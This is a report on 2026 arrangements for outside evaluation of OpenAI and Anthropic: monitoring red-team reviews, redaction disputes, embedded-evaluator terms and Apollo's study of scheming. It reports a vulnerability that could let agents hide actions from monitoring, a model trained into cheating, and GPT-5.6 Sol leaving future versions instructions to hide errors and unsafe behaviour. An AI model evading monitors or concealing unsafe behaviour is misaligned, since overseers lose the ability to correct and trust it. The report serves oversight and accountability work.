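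OpenAI published its own account of the incident on the same day, August 26. The reviewers had not seen it beforehand, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI used the reviewers' findings to write its account, so agreement between the two reports is weaker support than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

### The monitoring review

The other review ran from July 21 to August 11. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research set out to estimate what share of its agents' work OpenAI monitors and to find out whether the agents could disable or get around the monitoring. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), they could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation and the monitoring models' instructions and settings, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. The team investigating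 the Hugging Face attack had no comparable access. An outsider who can read a safeguard's code can look for faults that OpenAI's staff don't know about, while one who must request datasets depends on someone else's judgment of what is relevant.

CNA reports that both researchers were accompanied on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. These precautions resemble those of the secure room that Casper and colleagues proposed. They are some evidence that the idea is practical, although one pilot with two visitors is a small test.

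The reviewers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide many of their actions from monitoring. They detailed their findings in a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The public got a broad summary on October 22, more than ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike reviewers in some earlier evaluations, these reviewers had no right to disclose the redactions independently. They expected greater transparency in future evaluations. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, relaying a CNBC report, they explained that the pilot was never intended to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public.

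There is a good case for keeping the full report private, since a detailed list of weaknesses in a working safeguard would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. That case doesn't apply to the rule on redactions, because saying that OpenAI had removed something important would reveal no vulnerability. The Hugging Face report included such a statement without obvious harm. OpenAI told Reuters in October that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions, and described redacting confidential information as its standard practice. The monitoring pilot's terms were stricter. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research, one of four it announced in November, lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

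The reviewers also assessed the system only as it stood on or before July 21, and did not evaluate changes that OpenAI was already making. OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, and that the findings helped it strengthen the system as it expanded, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes. The public can therefore conclude that OpenAI's monitoring had serious weaknesses in July, and that two outsiders with access to the code could find them in three weeks. It must rely on OpenAI's word about whether the monitoring works now. OpenAI learned a great deal more, and the review may have been very useful if its purpose was to repair the system, but it gave others much less to rely on than the depth of access suggests.

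Given a choice, the reviewers might still have preferred deeper access with limits on publication to shallower access with full publication. The Hugging Face team saw less of OpenAI's systems but published more than 80 pages, and outsiders can dispute its methods and figures. A company that controls both access and publication can allow more of one while restricting the other.

### The dismissal of three employees

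Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, says two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak describes himself as OpenAI's main technical point of contact with METR.

OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. In an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said its internal investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in an open letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it generally keeps individual employment matters private.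 It did not give details of the breach.

The dismissed employees dispute OpenAI's account. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports Korbak's statement that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, and he called the stated reason for the dismissals a pretext. Wang wrote that remaining staff would conclude that working closely with outside safety groups could cost them their jobs.

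The two sides disagree less than their statements suggest. OpenAI denied punishing anyone for safety concerns, but that denial does not rule out contact with an evaluator as a factor. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported from unnamed sources that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside firm. Together, these accounts make it likely that communication with outsiders was at least part of the company's complaint.

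OpenAI has not said publicly what information the employees mishandled or which rule each of them broke. None of these accounts shows that METR received anything it should not have had, or that its published findings relied on such material. The employees base their belief about OpenAI's motive on their roles, the timing and what they say managers told them. This evidence is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it. It is also possible both that the employees broke policy and that OpenAI wanted to be rid of outspoken staff. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the internal investigation. The employees' side also has gaps, since none of the three responded to NPR's interview requests, according to KJZZ.

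The dispute matters for audits whichever account is right. Both summer reviews depended on staff explaining things that the documents did not. An engineer who doesn't know which answers to an evaluator would count as mishandling information has a reason to say less, and the evaluator may never notice what was left out. OpenAI had agreed to let the reviewers in, but on Korbak's account that did not protect the person whose job was to talk to them. Written rules on what employees may tell an auditor, agreed before the work starts, would protect staff from a charge invented later and give the company a clear case against anyone who did leak. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That had not happened by November, when OpenAI announced METR as one of four outside assessors.

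## What Anthropic, the evaluators and the White House proposed for embedded evaluation

Both summer reviews at OpenAI ended when the agreed work was done. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators stay inside AI companies permanently. Over the next five weeks, OpenAI, a large group of researchers, the White House and METR all published their own terms. They agreed fairly easily that outsiders should come in, but found it much harder to agree on what the outsiders could publish.

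### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. His plan starts with embedded evaluators because a promise to slow down means little unless outsiders can check it. Each frontier company would give an outside team ongoing access comparable to an employee's. The team would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) both during training and in finished models. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. But those supervisors answer to the regulator, whereas Anthropic would choose its own evaluators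 and could dismiss them.

Amodei also admits that long reports are no substitute for outside checks. Anthropic's documents on its models run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a sentence Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. The company's August risk report is an example. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in the private figures implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible,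 but only someone who had seen both versions could tell how much it left out.

Reuters reports that Amodei wants evaluators to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed employee-level access and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". It also wanted assessors and companies to agree on scope and access before testing, and companies to be able to protect sensitive information.

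Under both pledges, a company could let an evaluator publish every key finding and still remove the evidence for it. If the company decides what counts as "sensitive," it could remove a great deal.

### Conditions from the evaluators and the White House

On September 18, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". By October it had over 200 signatures. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. The signatories also want independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

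The clause on payment allows a company to pay its evaluator a fixed fee. Although the fee doesn't formally depend on the findings, an evaluator who hopes for another contract next year may still soften a report. The clause on commercial business covers some of this risk, but not for a small firm whose only business with the company is evaluation.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, has a standard called AEF-1, which several evaluation organisations have voluntarily adopted. NPR describes it as a set of "minimum operating conditions" with a list of questions about the circumstances of an evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. SecureBio's answers to those questions showed the public how rushed its test of OpenAI's Astra model was, and readers could compare them with the twenty business days that AEF-1 says are often necessary. But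 the standard did not get SecureBio more time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another group that tests AI models, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. AEF-1 therefore seems to help readers, who can discount a rushed test, more than it helps evaluators. That could change if evaluators refused work that fell short of the standard, but they would have to refuse together, or a company could pick one that accepts.

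METR made its own proposal on October 14, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. Timeliness matters because a report on a model's dangers is of little use once the company has replaced the model. The request for private interviews came about two weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, apparently in part over their contact with outsiders.

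The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the executives of six companies signed on September 29, is the least specific of these documents. One of the four safety measures on its single page is a pledge by the companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, but the Accord does not explain how the reviews should work. A company could apparently honour the pledge with a two-week review by a consultant who reads only what the company supplies. Trump has called the Accord "morally binding", and a company that ignored it might be embarrassed, but it would be harder to embarrass a company that hired a weak auditor.

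| Proposal | Access | Publication and disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's pledge, September 12 | Ongoing and comparable to an employee's | Key findings, without editorial control |
| OpenAI's position, September | Comparable to an employee's, with scope agreed beforehand | Assessors control their findings; companies protect sensitive information |
| Researchers' letter, September 18 | Broad access to the companies | Evaluators control their findings |
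| White House Accord, September 29 | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no details | No details |
| METR's proposal, October 14 | Private interviews with staff | Timely publication; openness about access limits and redactions |
| AEF-1 | At least 20 business days, in many cases | Evaluators disclose working conditions and conflicts of interest |

### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

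On the day the letter came out, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Faculty's tasks as evaluating models, red-teaming them (attacking them to expose faults), assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The partnership is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to bring in other evaluators and Accenture planned to work for other developers.

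Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It says it does so because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. A pooled fund would presumably keep an evaluator's income from depending on the one company it examines.

Accenture also has a much larger commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Accenture earns money by helping other businesses adopt Claude, so a harsh report on Claude's safety could cost it sales. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), so a harsh report on OpenAI's models could cost it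 sales too.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the researchers' letter argues against this kind of relationship. Anthropic and Accenture's joint business group, with tens of thousands of trained staff, seems clearly to be "significant commercial business". NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. When NPR asked for comment, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture referred it to the press releases.

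Choosing Accenture has some merit. Anthropic argues that the firm understands how businesses use AI in practice, which a small research group may not. Accenture could also survive losing Anthropic as a client, which some evaluators could not. Few qualified people have no ties to the industry. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the people being assessed.

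METR also has ties to AI companies. It has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and employees. But METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. If Anthropic stopped inviting it, METR would lose access but not income, whereas Accenture could lose its evaluation fees and damage a product line. Disclosure helps readers allow for personal ties, but a commercial stake of Accenture's size probably calls for more, such as a rule that the people who evaluate Claude do not report to anyone who sells it.

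Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical" because evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. When Anthropic made the announcement, what Faculty could see and how it would report were still undecided. On October 15, Anthropic said all its evaluator partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty, the first company Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator, was therefore not the first to get employee-level access.

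### The negotiations over publication

In mid-October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the private talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as October 5. About three weeks earlier, Amodei had promised evaluators freedom from editorial control, and OpenAI had said that they should have editorial independence. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8.

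Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It had told familiar evaluators that they would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the reviewers learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not the right to approve the full text of reports.

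Neither reply quite contradicts the report. Anthropic did not deny seeking control in some of its discussions, and confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI's denial concerned the full text, which leaves open how much of the text it might remove. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, so the exact demands remain uncertain, but it had also seen an existing contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

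Anthropic's reason for treating new evaluators differently is partly sound. A team that has never worked with a company's internal models may misread a log or mistake an old test for a current one. A right to comment would let the company point out such errors so the evaluator could correct them. A right to approve also lets the company block a report that is accurate but unwelcome. It gives new evaluators an incentive to please the company they are assessing, because they must establish a good relationship with it before they can publish freely. Anthropic might never abuse this power, but a new evaluator can't know that when it writes its first report.

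### When the secret is the evidence

Much of the conflict over publication arises because a single document can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Suppose an internal record shows that AI agents devised a training method that halved the cost of producing a stronger model. An evaluator would want to cite the record as evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, but a rival would want to copy the method. Removing the details would protect the company but leave readers unable to judge whether the agents had made an important discovery or a routine adjustment. Incidents raise the same problem. If a particular kind of training taught a model to cheat, explaining the cause may also reveal how the company trains its models.

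The companies' fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals has some basis. METR has disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either case. But a group that holds several companies' secrets would still be an attractive target.

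One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators as they work. OpenAI's monitoring review had already used such escorts. An escort can stop a visitor from copying a file, but the visitor may still remember what it contained. Escorts also conflict with METR's request for private interviews, because an engineer is less likely to describe a failure candidly while a colleague listens. It would be better to supervise evaluators when they work on the most sensitive systems, but not during interviews.

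A ban on evaluators working inside two companies at once would address leaks to rivals more directly. Its drawbacks depend on whether it covers individuals or whole organisations. A rule for individuals would let METR send one team to Anthropic and another to OpenAI, provided the teams kept their material apart. A rule for organisations would be much more damaging, because only a few dozen organisations in the world do this work, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom. It would also prevent one evaluator from comparing two companies' practices using the same methods, and disrupt Accenture's plan to work for several developers.

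Only the third measure controls what appears in a published report. It lets evaluators disclose that the company removed something, as the Hugging Face reviewers did. Saying only that material is missing is not much use, because readers need to know whether that material supports a main conclusion or a minor detail, and preferably whether the evaluator thinks the company was right to remove it.

### Anthropic's terms of October 15

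Anthropic announced more definite terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a day after METR made its proposal. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. First-tier evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may publicly challenge. Third-tier evaluators also get employee-level access, with publication rights similar to those of the second tier.

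METR was the only evaluator at the third tier. Six of its staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the withheld information. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This is useful assurance for staff who might worry about talking to outsiders, but a written rule protecting them would be stronger.

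Reuters and UA.News describe the limits differently. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR, while UA.News reports that Anthropic may remove material in those categories from a publication. If Reuters is right, METR cannot examine a risk that arises from a model's design. If METR could examine the risk but might not be able to explain it to the public, as UA.News's account implies, that would be considerably better for an auditor, because METR could still use the information in its conclusions.

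SecureBio started at the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio had assessed the report before that one as a pilot and made the results public. Anthropic said that once the new review was finished it might let SecureBio see more and publish more freely, but no published rule set out what SecureBio had to do to move up. A requirement unrelated to the content of its reports, such as a security check or a set number of completed reviews, would have removed most of the suspicion that a favourable review helps an evaluator gain access.

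### METR's November report

On November 5, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's team had worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, much as it had used OpenAI's credits in the summer.

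METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times, compared with the 1.7 times Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference to its inclusion of new models that Anthropic had not released. An auditor limited to public models could not have made that correction.

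The publication rules gave Anthropic more control than its October terms did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

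This tells readers more than a redaction notice alone would, but it can't replace the evidence. METR found no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh them. Review by other experts is most useful for this kind of evidence, but they had no opportunity to examine it.

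Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The argument about risk is serious, but both reasons support removing the same passages, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have made the same cuts for safety alone. Anthropic did let METR publish a conclusion that was awkward for a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. This is some evidence that it wasn't suppressing bad news, though it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might see rapid progress as good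 news.

McCandlish also said that this work began well before Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The report therefore shows how Anthropic used a broad redaction right, but not how it would use the narrower one from October. An assessment that METR publishes under the third-tier terms will be a fairer test of that, especially if the evidence of a risk concerns a model's architecture.

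Later in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for future legislation: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how far AI may speed up its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei also wrote that the White House Accord had advocated similar steps across the industry. That is a generous reading, because a company could keep the Accord's pledge without embedding any outside evaluators. A law could settle who selects the evaluator and who decides disputed redactions, both of which Anthropic's voluntary terms leave to Anthropic.

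## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training as well as before release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, notes that the company named no partner and set no terms of access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a research company whose tools analyse what happens inside a model. OpenAI said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access, which would require much more.

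The timing of the access is new because, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, companies used to bring in outside reviewers only shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model is not enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. It wants third parties to examine earlier checkpoints, training transcripts, the rewards the model received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Assessors could use those records to see when a bad behavior began, even if the finished model has learned to hide it.

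### What each assessor agreed to do

According to ITPro, OpenAI says assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. The four agreements therefore differ considerably. The table draws on statements from the assessors and OpenAI, and on press reports. A dash means these sources give no specific term for that assessor on that point.

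| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and would safeguards detect it? | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its tests and monitors missed? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | What do a model's internals reveal about training problems and unwanted behaviour? |
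| Duration | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Staff | Six | – | – | Interpretability researchers |
| Models and records | Selected models and checkpoints; relevant code and training data; training transcripts with rewards; monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chain of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; safety cases | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
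| Who approves the assessor's staff | – | – | OpenAI | – |
| Employees open to interview | Those OpenAI authorises; Apollo may suggest names | – | Researchers OpenAI has approved | – |
| Payment | – | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | – |
| Redaction right | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information | – |
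| Publication | Two reports, with limits on what employees say | – | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |
| Disputes | – | – | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee | – |

OpenAI's announcement also has general protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. The protocols for publishing include responsible disclosure periods, a computer security term for delays that give a company time to fix a flaw before others learn of it.

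METR's main assessment concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the rewards it earns. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR may set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments within it. This fills a gap left by the Hugging Face investigation, whose terms excluded the role of training. The assessment is still much narrower than METR's October proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than that proposal, and the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the arrangement extremely narrow. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second, broader review of monitoring but have not settled its scope.

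Of the four agreements, Goodfire's is the least like an audit. Its researchers will study the internals of OpenAI's models, a kind of access that no outside evaluator had piloted on a closed model as of January, according to Charnock and colleagues. But OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of this work and will use it to improve the models. Goodfire's stated tasks include debugging unwanted behaviour and improving alignment, according to Mother Jones. If Goodfire helps to repair a model and then reports on its alignment, it is partly judging its own work. thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which suggests that it values its independence. Its work may make the models safer, but a reader looking for a check on OpenAI's claims will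 probably learn more from the other three assessors.

### Transluce's right to report refusals

Transluce may ask for more access as its work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says it will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

Suppose Transluce is studying a test for deception and has received transcripts only from the last month. It asks for earlier ones, and OpenAI declines. Transluce can then write that OpenAI refused its request for earlier transcripts, and that it therefore cannot say whether the test has become easier to pass. Readers still don't know what those transcripts contain, but they know who made the decision and which conclusion it weakened. A general statement that "access was limited" would leave out both facts.

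OpenAI's earlier terms were less favourable to outside assessors. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. METR disclosed this condition at the top of the post, but a company that must approve the text can still object to any sentence about what it withheld. Transluce has editorial control over its report, and it can list refusals even if OpenAI objects at the end of the pilot.

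The right may also influence OpenAI before a report is published. A refusal that will appear in a public report harms the company more than a private one, which gives OpenAI a reason to limit its refusals to those it can defend. The right works less well for material that Transluce doesn't know exists. An assessor can't request a set of abandoned tests if nobody has mentioned them, and their absence from the list of refusals could falsely reassure readers. OpenAI's right to redact non-public information could also make the list less informative, because even the name of a dataset may be confidential. Transluce's published terms don't address this, although Transluce could presumably describe the request in general terms.

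The terms also let OpenAI review and approve the Transluce staff who will work on site, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are ordinary, but "confidentiality" is broad enough that OpenAI could use it to exclude a researcher who has criticised the company in public. The right to report refusals covers requests for access, so it would not clearly cover the rejection of a staff member.

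### Results that only the board committee will see

Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is allowed to publish results only about released models.

If one of OpenAI's tests reliably caught deception in a released model but missed most of it in a stronger internal one, Transluce could publish only the first result. Its report would be accurate, but readers would overestimate the test. Transluce is allowed to say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and in this case it would need to. It is less clear how much it could say without revealing the second result. Even stating "our conclusions apply only to released models" next to the finding would be a useful warning.

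OpenAI has some reason for the rule, since rivals could learn from results on an unreleased model what it can do and when to expect it. But an internal model can do harm without being released, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and the rule hides results about the models for which there is the least outside evidence. It does less damage to Transluce's assessment than it would to Apollo's, because Transluce is judging the quality of OpenAI's tests, and some faults in a test will show up on any model.

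The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce describes it as an independent oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit parent. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

The committee, which has authority over the company, can compare the full report with the public one. It could notice if OpenAI's staff cut a finding because it was embarrassing, and it could act on a danger in an internal model that Transluce cannot mention in public. But the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance, and the terms Transluce published do not require it to respond to the report or explain its decisions. Sending the same text to a regulator would protect trade secrets nearly as well and would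 put the decision outside the company. Even so, sending the full text to the committee is a real improvement on sending it only to the staff whose work the assessor criticises.

### Apollo's rules on employees and unfavourable evidence

Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) adds that formal conversations must be recorded. If an unauthorised employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to the NPR article that HeadTopics reproduces.

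Apollo can publish a finding from these conversations only if OpenAI confirms the information in a formal attestation or independent evidence supports the finding. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor flagged suspicious behaviour during training and that the team continued anyway. Apollo first looks for the alert in the monitoring records. If it finds the alert and a note of the decision, it can publish the finding based on those records, subject to redaction. If it finds nothing, it asks OpenAI to attest. OpenAI might confirm the account, correct it, or refuse. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest and that this left a question about training unresolved, but it can't publish the engineer's account.

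The rule guards against mistakes, since employees misremember things and one engineer may not know why another team made a decision. A formal statement also makes the company responsible for its accuracy, and OpenAI would find it hard to disown later. But interviews are most valuable for learning things that nobody wrote down, and the company has the least incentive to confirm those when they reflect badly on it. A request for attestation could also often reveal who talked, because OpenAI authorises the employees and keeps a record of formal conversations. After the dismissals of three safety researchers this autumn, that risk may be enough to make an engineer cautious.

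OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because sharing it is technically infeasible, or for security or intellectual property reasons. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because it could be unfavourable to the company. According to the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

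The promise rules out a motive for withholding material, and outsiders can rarely prove a motive. It is easiest to keep when the material is unfavourable but not otherwise sensitive, such as a chart showing that a monitor missed half of its test cases. Much of the evidence Apollo wants is sensitive for other reasons too. For example, a set of rewards that taught a model to deceive is unfavourable to OpenAI and also shows how the company trains its models. OpenAI could withhold it as intellectual property without breaking its promise, whatever its real reason.

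Apollo can check whether OpenAI keeps the promise more easily for redactions than for access. Apollo has already read any paragraph OpenAI asks it to remove, so it can judge whether the secret is worth protecting and tell readers how the cut affects their ability to assess Apollo's conclusions. If OpenAI declines to hand over a dataset, Apollo sees only the reason OpenAI gives. The promise would be much stronger if an independent person could inspect the dataset and rule on that reason. The Safety and Security Committee is an obvious choice if OpenAI wants to keep such disputes in-house.

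### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment and control mechanisms, or those of their successors. UA.News reports a similar case at OpenAI, where GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave future versions of itself instructions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

OpenAI's announcement divides the question into four claims, which Apollo will assess in two stages:

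1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo plans one report on the first claim and another on the remaining three. Together, the four claims would make a fairly complete argument. If training gives a model no reason to subvert its controls, determined testers can't provoke it to try, the record of its internal use is clean, and monitors would have caught an attempt, then the model is probably safe in this respect. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record is reassuring only if the monitors work.

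They also require different evidence. The first requires training data, rewards and a series of checkpoints, and the second requires permission to test the models. For the third, Apollo needs records of what models did while OpenAI's staff used them. For the fourth, it needs the models' reasoning and the monitors that read it.

### The dispute over "one part of one model's training"

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that this evidence was not being provided. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the assessment's entire scope. Outside experts told TechCrunch that such a limit would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their developers intend.

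Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts and the monitors, as well as contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were continuing. Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff also replied, saying the "part" in question was the entire training trajectory of an upcoming frontier model.

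These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Chen confirmed that the run in question is the reinforcement learning run on which OpenAI has used the most computing power. Reinforcement learning comes after a frontier model has learned from a huge body of text and, usually, from examples of good answers. Even a complete and enormous reinforcement learning run can therefore be only one part of a model's training. If the staff member meant the earlier stages too, his account goes further than Chen's.

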